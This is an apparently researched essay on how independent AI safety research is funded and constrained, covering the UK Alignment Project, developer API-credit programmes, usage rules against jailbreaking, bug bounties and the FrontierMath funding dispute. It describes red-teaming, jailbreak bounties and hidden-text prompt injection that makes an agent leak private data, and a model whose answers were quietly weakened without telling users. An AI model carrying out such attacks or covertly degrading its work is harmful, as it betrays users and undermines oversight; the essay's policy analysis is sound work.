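The winning projects vary widely. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they are studying what happens when designers can make an AI system forget things, which they can't do with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read.

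Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, so the fund's conflicts of interest extend beyond companies. Two of the other six advisers UK AISI lists have links to developers. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. Nothing suggests that any of the three helped decide individual grants, and UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage on.

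### Did the funders influence the selection?

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". It said the grant would only increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could afford.

This seems to conflict with what UK AISI had told applicants. In the *Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the first round, it wrote that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" and that final decisions would follow from the reviews. It wrote more cautiously in the *Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that "certain funders" might apply additional scoring methods, while a selection board would make the funding decisions.

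Both accounts can be true. The guidance gave funders a permission they may not have used. OpenAI also joined late. UK AISI had planned to decide on the grants in November 2025, and OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026, when the institute announced the winners. If the reviewers had finished by then, OpenAI's money could only have funded more projects from further down their list. If the 60 projects share the whole £27 million, the average grant is about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of them.

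Even if a company accepts the reviewers' verdict on every proposal, it can still exert influence by choosing which approved projects to pay for. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI specified in its announcement which projects OpenAI's money supports, or who assigned the money to them.

UK AISI's account of the round mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board but no separate scores from funders. This is only weak evidence that the funders had no part in the selection, since a short announcement would probably omit such details. OpenAI's assurance also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS were backers before applications opened, so they could have scored proposals from the start of the second stage. UK AISI could resolve this in a few lines by disclosing which funders scored applications and whether their scores changed any result.

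### What grantees may publish

The DSIT grant agreement is more reassuring than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published about its fellowships. Grantees own whatever they produce, and the government gets a free licence to use and publish the material. Grantees can charge the cost of publishing their results to the grant, and the agreement doesn't appear to require them to get anyone's approval before they publish.

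The department has considerable power over a project once it starts. It pays monthly in arrears and reviews progress every month. It can change the funded work on reasonable notice, but the recipient can't, and either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. The department can also stop paying or demand its money back if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority [the department] into disrepute". A university might therefore worry about a researcher who publicly attacked the government's handling of AI. It would have less to fear from a paper that embarrassed OpenAI, because this clause protects only the department.

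The definition of confidential information is also very broad and includes anything either party develops during the project. However, grantees have to keep such information secret only if it belongs to the department, and the results belong to the grantees. The clause is probably harmless to ordinary publication, but a cautious university lawyer might want it reworded. UK AISI warned applicants that the terms were typically not negotiable.

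These terms apply only to projects that DSIT pays for. Other funders can use their own agreements, and UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. It advised them to check with the funder before sharing results. Another backer, Renaissance Philanthropy, is helping to administer OpenAI's money, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the projects it funds come under DSIT's terms or different ones. Researchers funded by OpenAI may be as free to publish as those funded by the government, but outsiders cannot tell unless OpenAI releases the agreement.

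A second round might have made these rules clearer. In February 2026 the UK government promised one for that summer. But by mid-August UK AISI had announced on *The Alignment Project*'s website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. UK AISI had expected most projects to last 6 to 24 months, so some of the first grantees will need new money before they know whether the fund will reopen.

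### How much does an independent administrator help?

An independent administrator mainly protects researchers who have criticised a company or might do so. When OpenAI ran its own fund, a researcher who had criticised OpenAI would have had to apply to OpenAI for money. Meridian and UK AISI had no product to defend, and their staff did not work for the companies whose models the applicants might study.

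| | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $10 million | Over $10 million | Over £27 million |
| Source of the money | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Four developers and several philanthropists | Governments, philanthropists, investors and companies; about a fifth from OpenAI |
| Administrator | OpenAI | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AISI |
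| Who chose the projects | OpenAI | Meridian's evaluators at first; unclear for the second round | Expert reviewers and a selection board, with separate scoring by funders allowed |
| What came with the money | Contact with OpenAI researchers | No access beyond deployed models | Computing time, API credits, advice from UK AISI |

Having several funders also helps, but less if they are all in the same business. Four developers back the AI Safety Fund, so no single one could easily use it to embarrass a rival or protect only itself. But they share some interests, and probably none of them is keen to pay for scrutiny of its release decisions. The Alignment Project's mix of backers is better in this respect because it includes the Canadian and Australian governments, which don't sell frontier models.

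A government has its own interests, though. When the UK government announced OpenAI's contribution, it presented alignment research as a way to build public trust in AI and encourage adoption. UK AISI also depends on developers in its other work. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and a developer could restrict that access. This gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, much as the prospect of a job does for a fellow. There is no evidence that this incentive affected any grant.

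By withholding data, developers can prevent a fund from supporting some research without ever talking to its administrator, even if that administrator is completely impartial. Both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project reasonably judged whether each project was feasible. But a study of how well OpenAI supervises its own agents would need the company's logs, and unless OpenAI has already agreed to provide them, a fair reviewer has to mark the proposal down as impractical. Researchers know this, so most will not apply.

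### OpenAI's case for a division of labour

OpenAI considers some of this a sensible division of labor. When it announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it argued that developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It said outsiders can do as well or better on theory, new conceptual frameworks and "blue-sky ideas" that don't fit any one company's plans. It mentioned fields such as computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are for computers), game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

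It also argued that outside researchers who start from different assumptions are worth funding as insurance, even if most of their work is never needed. Developers mostly improve their safety methods step by step as they build and release stronger models. A breakthrough might change the nature of the problem and make those methods useless, and if everyone had worked on the same methods, no alternatives would be ready.

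This second argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on outsiders lacking access. Bergemann and Morris are unlikely to leave their university posts to join a safety team, and they can analyse incentives without seeing a model's weights. It also helps that they don't hear every day why OpenAI's researchers think their approach will work.

The first argument relies on comparative advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team at OpenAI can complete either four experiments on frontier models or two theoretical papers in a year, while a university team can complete one experiment or one paper. The OpenAI team is better at both, but it gives up two experiments for each paper it writes, while the university team gives up only one. Together they will get more done if the university team concentrates on theory.

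Now suppose OpenAI gives the university team access to its internal models and enough computing time to complete three experiments a year instead of one. To write a theoretical paper, the university team now has to give up three experiments, while the OpenAI team gives up two. The comparative advantage has switched, and the university should do the experiments. The real numbers are unknown, and access would not make every academic group this productive. But the example shows that OpenAI's own decisions about access are part of the reason outsiders are at a disadvantage in experimental work, so OpenAI can't justify those decisions by treating the disadvantage as fixed.

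Computing power is a better reason for the division than access is. It is expensive whoever uses it, and a company might reasonably prefer to give it to staff who already know the systems. Security is also a fair reason to restrict the deepest levels of access. Neither reason justifies barring outsiders from reading a selection of monitoring logs in a secure room.

OpenAI's argument also leaves out work whose value depends on who does it. Comparative advantage is about who can produce the most research, and it assumes that a result is worth the same whoever produces it. That is roughly true of a theorem, which other mathematicians can check, but a safety test of a company's unreleased model is worth more to the public if someone outside the company runs it.

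It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI gave the money to keep outsiders away from its systems. UK AISI had chosen the fund's topics months before OpenAI joined, and the institute explained in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that the balance of its research agenda largely reflected its teams' and collaborators' past work. It had no preference between theory and experiment. OpenAI has also paid for outside tests of released models through the AI Safety Fund, and has let METR use some of its most capable internal models. Most of the theorists who won grants would never have tried to audit an AI company, so the money hasn't diverted them from that work.

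The effect on the field as a whole is a stronger concern. OpenAI could have supported many kinds of independent research, and it gave $7.5 million to a fund whose two main questions are how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Neither question is about whether developers are behaving responsibly. A young researcher choosing between a theoretical project with a grant available and an audit with neither money nor access will usually choose the theoretical project. If many do, fewer people will have the skills to check a developer's work when one finally agrees to give them access.

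OpenAI could easily answer this objection by attaching some access to its next grant. For example, it could let UK AISI choose a few grantees each year to run experiments on an internal model, on terms the institute had negotiated and published. OpenAI would still have some control over what the grantees saw, but outsiders would no longer be limited to theory and released products. Alignment Project grantees who want to experiment on a developer's closed models can currently get cloud computing and API credits, but the credits cover only models the public can already use, and the developer still sets the rules.

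## API credits and the rules that bind outside testers

Researchers who have neither a fellowship nor a grant can ask a developer for free use of its models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers them up to $1,000 in API credits to study the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. OpenAI particularly encourages applications from people early in their careers or with little money. But recipients must follow the same usage rules as other customers, and these rules forbid some of the tests safety researchers most want to run.

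### What $1,000 of credits can do

The credits work with any publicly available OpenAI model and expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants then wait about four to six weeks for their credits, so someone who applies in early April might not start until August. Applicants need a current affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, which rules out people who work alone. Anyone who needs more credits can apply again and describe their progress.

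An OpenAI fellow who used the full $15,000 a month that Scholars World lists for computing would spend $1,000 in about two days. Whether $1,000 is enough depends on the experiment. Suppose, with invented prices, that a short answer costs two cents and a long task carried out by an AI agent costs $5. The credits would then buy 50,000 answers, which is plenty for many studies, but only 200 runs of the agent. If the agent did something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of never seeing it would be:

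0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, the chance of missing it rises to about 82%. Credits on this scale are therefore better suited to studying a model's common behaviour than to studying rare agent failures, which may be more dangerous.

Some of the questions OpenAI suggests are also hard to answer with credits alone. In its call for applications, OpenAI asks how its models work "mechanistically", which black-box access can't show. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* leaves out this question and adds others that researchers can study from outside, such as the economic effects of AI and the design of interfaces.

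### Publishing the results

OpenAI asks applicants to read its *Sharing & publication policy*, which is fairly generous. The company welcomes research on its API and does not ask to approve papers before they are published. It wants researchers to report any safety or security problem immediately. If a paper concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". That could mean fixing the flaw, but the wording is broad enough to include closing an account.

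The policy is also old and may not describe how OpenAI now treats research papers. Its suggested disclosure statement is for authors who wrote with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Still, the policy is public and lets recipients of credits publish, whereas the fellows' contracts are private.

### Tests that the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but OpenAI does not explain how to distinguish this from forbidden testing. Measuring how often a model gets medical facts wrong is presumably allowed. Checking whether a persistent user can get it to help with a crime may not be, although the result matters more for safety.

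In its call for proposals, OpenAI invites work on "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does, but tells applicants that the usage policies still apply to them. This weakens any argument by a researcher with credits that OpenAI solicited the testing by funding it.

An earlier version of OpenAI's rules, which WiredWhite reproduces on its website, allowed people to circumvent safeguards for research that followed the sharing and publication policy. The current version has no such exemption, so researchers need OpenAI's permission, which it may grant to "specific partners" case by case.

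Researchers who receive a warning or lose access can appeal through OpenAI's help centre if they think the company made a mistake. OpenAI's FAQ gives the same advice to people who suspect that their research got them banned. It does not offer them a separate reviewer who understands safety research, or a deadline for a decision. A graduate student who wins an appeal could therefore regain access too late to finish a project before a conference deadline.

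### Anthropic's programme and its two exceptions

Anthropic also offers $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, for safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, it reviews applications monthly, while OpenAI reviews them quarterly. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to rejected applicants. The programme doesn't provide unreleased models or fine-tuning.

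Recipients get no exemption from Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forbids jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. Anthropic may slow down, suspend or close the account of anyone it suspects of breaking the rules, and banned users may not switch to another account. Anthropic also forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, so an outsider would have to ask before repeating the subliminal learning experiment with Claude as the teacher. OpenAI's equivalent rule covers only models intended to replace or compete with its own.

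Anthropic gives researchers two ways to test its safeguards with permission. One is to work closely with an employee, who can ask the company to exempt the researcher's account. This may be a sensible way to establish trust, but it favours people who already know someone at the company, and Anthropic's critics are probably less likely to.

The other is a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, in this case about biological threats. Approved testers get free use of a model for this purpose. They have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

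Secrecy makes sense while a flaw could still help someone build a biological weapon. It is harder to justify once the flaw no longer works, because other developers could learn from it and the public could judge how effective the safeguards had been. Anthropic is less strict about disclosing ordinary software vulnerabilities. Under its terms, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, the company supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing.

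A researcher who wants to test Claude's resistance to jailbreaks and has no collaborator at Anthropic must either work without permission and risk losing their account, or join the bounty program and let Anthropic decide whether they can share the results.

### Why safety testing can look like misuse

A researcher testing whether a model will help with fraud has to ask it for that help, probably hundreds of times and in many ways. A fraudster would send similar requests. The developer sees the requests but not the intention behind them, and at this scale it has to rely heavily on automated detection.

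Anthropic takes action when an organisation's activity reaches "violation rate thresholds". If the rate is the share of requests that break the rules, a laboratory that uses its account only for red teaming would almost certainly exceed the threshold, while a criminal who also uses Claude for ordinary emails might stay below it.

Developers can't exempt from their rules everyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals would make the same claim, and dangerous instructions are dangerous no matter who asked for them. But a developer has a stake in what safety researchers find, and it also decides whose accounts stay open. It could close a critic's account for breaking a rule it seldom enforces against anyone else, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the criticism played a part.

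Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. To protect the researchers' anonymity, they gave details of only one case. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. It gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars.

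This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from informal conversations among people who already do such research, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the rules had deterred. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Fear of suspension may do more damage than suspension itself, since researchers need the same accounts for all their other work. Some may choose a milder topic or share a finding only with friends, which would be a form of the self-censorship Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

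### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise a legal and a technical "safe harbour" to researchers who act in good faith.

The proposal's legal promise was that developers would not sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical protections. Companies might use either law against a researcher who had got a model to break its rules. A developer making the promise would treat such research as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service. It also could not reserve the right to decide by itself who had acted in good faith, a right that Anthropic and Meta both reserved at the time.

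Protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, not their employer or reputation. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or invading their privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company's promise could not protect them from criminal charges, such as for generating illegal images, so Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance on criminal liability.

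The technical promise covered researchers' accounts, because a researcher who can't be sued still can't finish the work without access. Developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and would restore any account they had suspended by mistake. They would also have to explain their decisions and could not restrict research because it went against their interests.

Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits separate researchers from criminals by vetting applicants and giving them traceable access to the API. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. The company whose product was being tested would no longer decide who got access, although it could still weaken the scheme by refusing to work with institutions that had criticised it.

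*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect. That system matters because the same weakness often appears in several companies' models, and a researcher who reports it to one company may not know who else to tell.

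### What developers have adopted

In a policy brief on the 2024 paper, Stanford HAI, a research institute, noted that none of the seven developers the researchers examined offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI partially addressed this after reading a draft of the proposal, by extending its existing legal protection for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety.

In a 2024 copy of its bounty terms, OpenAI paid nothing for jailbreaks but promised legal protection to people who studied them under its rules. The terms overrode other agreements where they conflicted, so they could have protected someone who broke the ordinary usage policies. In return, researchers had to keep flaws confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI may have changed these terms since.

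In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. As CyberScoop describes it, the framework mainly provides the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues wanted. The promise not to sue does not prevent a company from closing a researcher's account. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's requests for comment.

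Developers have meanwhile expanded their own bounties. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched one for safety problems such as hidden text that makes an AI agent leak its user's private information. This public programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, including one that pays approved testers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. The rewards are much larger than a grant of credits, but the company chooses the question and, in the private campaigns, the testers. Bounties work well for finding flaws that a developer already wants to fix. They work less well for studying, say, how often a chatbot flatters unhappy users, because there is no single bug to report.

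### Less restricted models for approved applicants

Developers now give some outsiders models with looser safeguards. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI has a special access programme for selected life-science institutions that already have service agreements with it. These institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could serve either medicine or weapons, but the models still refuse requests connected with weapons. OpenAI continues to monitor the institutions for abuse.

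Safety researchers in other fields don't appear to have an equivalent. Someone who studies whether a model can manipulate people could also benefit from a helpful-only version. Anthropic names only the two programmes above as examples in its usage policy, and reserves non-public models for "a very limited number" of partners that test them before release. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions could cover such a study, but the company doesn't publish an application process alongside the rule.

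OpenAI has offered broader access in the past. In December 2024, it announced in *Early access for safety testing* that safety researchers could apply to study its next frontier models before public release, though not necessarily versions with fewer safeguards.

The verification programmes weaken one objection to the technical safe harbour, that developers can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Developers already check the credentials of biologists and security specialists, whose requests are among the most dangerous. Checking a psychologist who studies manipulation should be no harder. But it would take staff time, and a company has more commercial reason to check a drug laboratory that may become a large customer.

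The size of the credit grants suggests similar priorities. University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) advertised up to $20,000 in credits for scientists who use Claude in their research, 20 times what Anthropic normally gives safety researchers. Biology may need more computing, but a safety researcher who wanted to run agents thousands of times could use $20,000 too.

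### What credits cannot buy

More credits would let outside testers send more queries to the same public models. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, mainly for mathematics and the sciences. The offer did not address many AI researchers' request for model weights and training data, as Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) pointed out.

Researchers with API credits may still not know what they are testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models and did not tell users when this happened. According to the model's system card, a 319-page safety document quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt or the model's internal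 activity rather than switch the user to a different model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company agreed to make the safeguards visible after researchers objected.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card, so a close reader would have known about it but could not have told which answers it affected. An outsider measuring how well Fable 5 could build its successors, an important safety question, might have recorded a low score and underestimated the model.

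The largest gap concerns what happens after release. A researcher with credits can pretend to be a lonely teenager or a patient asking for medical advice, but can't see how real teenagers and patients use the product or what happens to them afterwards. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists the records that only developers have: user conversation logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, and internal measurements of how models perform.

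They also collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Of these, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

The companies had increasingly focused their safety research on pre-release alignment and testing, and had given less attention to problems such as bias, which often show up in use. A separate keyword search found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright.

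The figure for university papers was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid these subjects because they lack data, but the study does not show that this is the main reason. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed relevant papers that used other words. Companies also keep some research to themselves, so a developer may know a great deal about how its chatbot affects users without having published a paper about it.

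Anthropic has published some research on real-world use of Claude, using Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that the research covered users of Anthropic's own app but not the businesses that reach Claude through the API. Those businesses may add their own instructions and safeguards, or leave safeguards out, so their customers may face different risks.

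Strauss and colleagues want developers to give outside researchers structured access to records of how deployed systems behave. Developers would have to protect users' privacy, and might worry that the records would help people sue them. Despite these real difficulties, a company could still let researchers run agreed analyses on its own servers and take away only the totals. The researchers could then at least check whether a failure they had produced in a test was also happening to customers.

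## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by a company it tested

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark for AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built it with money from OpenAI, which then used it to promote a new model. Developers usually decide how much outside researchers can see, but in this case OpenAI could also see the researchers' private materials. FrontierMath tests capability rather than safety, but many safety tests also use private questions that are scored automatically, and a developer that paid for one could get the same kind of access.

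*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark on 8 November 2024 as a collection of hundreds of problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, because a model's training data may include published problems and their solutions. The answers are large numbers or other complicated mathematical objects that a program can check and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. None of the six leading models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

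### How the sponsorship came out

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. About seven hours earlier, Epoch had added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch had not publicly mentioned OpenAI's involvement before then, and it did not disclose in the new sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

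In January 2025 an Epoch contractor drew attention to the arrangement in a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor wrote that many people who had worked on the benchmark, probably including some of the paper's named authors, had not known where the money came from. Epoch had asked contractors to sign nondisclosure agreements and, to prevent leaks, told them not to email the problems or type them into common online editors, so many contributors assumed that nobody outside Epoch would see their work.

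Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data.

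Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* soon gave a slightly different account. According to Epoch, the contract required OpenAI's permission to publicly reveal the company's role, but did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and the details of the deal. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI was therefore at least partly responsible for the six weeks of public silence, but Epoch was responsible for not telling some of the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

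### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It receives the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a small set, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, who could not study the problems in advance.

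The only limit on OpenAI's use of the problems seems to have been what Besiroglu called a "verbal agreement" not to train models on them. Commenters on LessWrong urged Epoch to get this in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders might be unable to check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

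A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten versions of a model and each can solve 25% of problems of this kind. On a test of 180 problems, luck alone would typically move each score about three percentage points up or down. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the ten will score about 30% on average. If the company announces only that score, it overstates the model's ability by about five points. The company could also run the test on many small experimental models to find out which training methods work best, which would make its later models better at mathematics.

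Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. One commenter thought work on the problems had begun only around September, which would have left little time to do so. But Meyer (2025) reported in *Manipulative and disgraceful* that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used its access when training o3.

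### How a held-out set works

A held-out set is a part of a test that the developer doesn't get to see in full. If a model has learned the answers to the visible problems, it should do better on those than on the held-out ones. The tester has to choose the held-out problems at random, because otherwise one group might be harder than the other. A gap too large to be explained by chance then suggests that something has leaked.

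Epoch did not have a finished held-out set when OpenAI announced the o3 score. Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong gave the impression that one already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch then confirmed that the set was unfinished. Epoch planned to let OpenAI see the set's 50 problems but not the solutions.

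The final held-out set is slightly larger, at 53 problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, but to the solutions for only 237 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 held out.

A ten-point gap looks suspicious, but Epoch found that it was not statistically significant. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves such a gap, is roughly:

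√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

By the usual standard, a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to luck. This held-out set could therefore reveal that a model had memorised most of the solutions, but it would probably not reveal a five-point advantage.

Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems that OpenAI also paid for. Epoch made two of them public, gave OpenAI 28 others with their solutions, and withheld both the problems and the solutions for the remaining 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, the opposite of what a leak would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that five of them were among the 20 withheld from OpenAI.

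Withholding the problems as well as the solutions makes a stronger test. OpenAI could, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 and train a model on their work. Scores on both groups of problems would then rise, leaving no gap. Even a fully hidden set can't reveal every advantage. If OpenAI used the visible problems to learn what kind of mathematics FrontierMath tests, it could train its models on similar material and raise their scores on the hidden problems too.

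Testing a model on its developer's servers also exposes the problems to the developer. Epoch ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers "for data security". It could do this because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, so testers have to trust them not to collect the questions.

### Two scores for o3

Epoch published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. The model scored about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), less than half the figure OpenAI had announced in December.

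The difference has several innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested that version, said the released model was different and used less computing power at every available setting. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power to answer each question. Business Ghana noted that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched Epoch's result.

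The test had also changed, with OpenAI using 180 problems from a November version and Epoch using 290 from a February version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have had a better "scaffold", the software that lets a model run code and organise its work.

The drop from 25% to 10% is weak evidence of whether OpenAI misused the problems, because the model, the computing power and the test all changed at once, and OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in both cases. The December score is some evidence that the model hadn't simply memorised the solutions, since it would then probably have got far more than a quarter of the problems right. But many people who heard the announcement probably assumed that the model OpenAI was about to sell could do what the one in the demonstration did.

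### The harm that secrecy did

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or otherwise used it improperly. The late disclosure was still harmful, above all to the mathematicians, who were told in January, too late to make an informed choice about whether to take part. Commenters on LessWrong, including the contractor who wrote the post, were sure that some would have refused to work for an AI company. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit. Some probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous progress in AI, and would not have wanted to give a developer a better way to measure its own progress. No one appears to have surveyed the contributors, so the number who would have refused is unknown.

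Because of the secrecy, few people in December knew that OpenAI owned the test and had most of the answers, so few knew to treat the o3 score with some caution until someone else repeated it. When the facts came out, some critics went to the other extreme. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the industry's claims, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". If the score was honest, OpenAI damaged its credibility needlessly, because by then it had no simple way to prove that it had behaved properly.

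Some commenters thought the fuss was excessive. One considered the undisclosed funding "relatively minor" and OpenAI's exclusive access the real problem. The two problems have different remedies. If Epoch had named its sponsor from the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute, but OpenAI would still have had an advantage over its competitors. Withholding the solutions to a good held-out set reduces the damage that access can do, but it wouldn't satisfy a contributor who objects to working for OpenAI.

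In a safety test, a developer would usually want its model to get a low score. If a company paid for a private set of questions about making biological weapons and could see them all, it could train its model to refuse those exact questions. The model might still answer slightly different ones. A held-out set would also help reveal this, because the model would refuse the visible questions more often than the hidden ones. But people would only think to look for that difference if they knew the company had access.

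### New terms and new funders

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

It also changed the terms of a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences, one of the AI Safety Fund's backers, paid for the pilot, and according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch is the sole owner. The solutions can't leak because nobody knows them. For each problem, Epoch writes a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution, and it sells access to these verifiers. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI promised to sell access to everyone on the same terms and never exclusively. OpenAI was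 the only buyer as of July 2026, so in practice it may still be the only developer that can check its models' attempts whenever it likes, though any other developer can end that advantage by paying the fee.

Epoch still works for several of the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI since 2025, and discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. Most of its income comes from donors, though. The largest, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept the right to publish its results. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4, or one problem out of 48, and explained that technical errors had affected eight of the attempts. This is some evidence, though limited, that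 a paying client can get an unflattering result.

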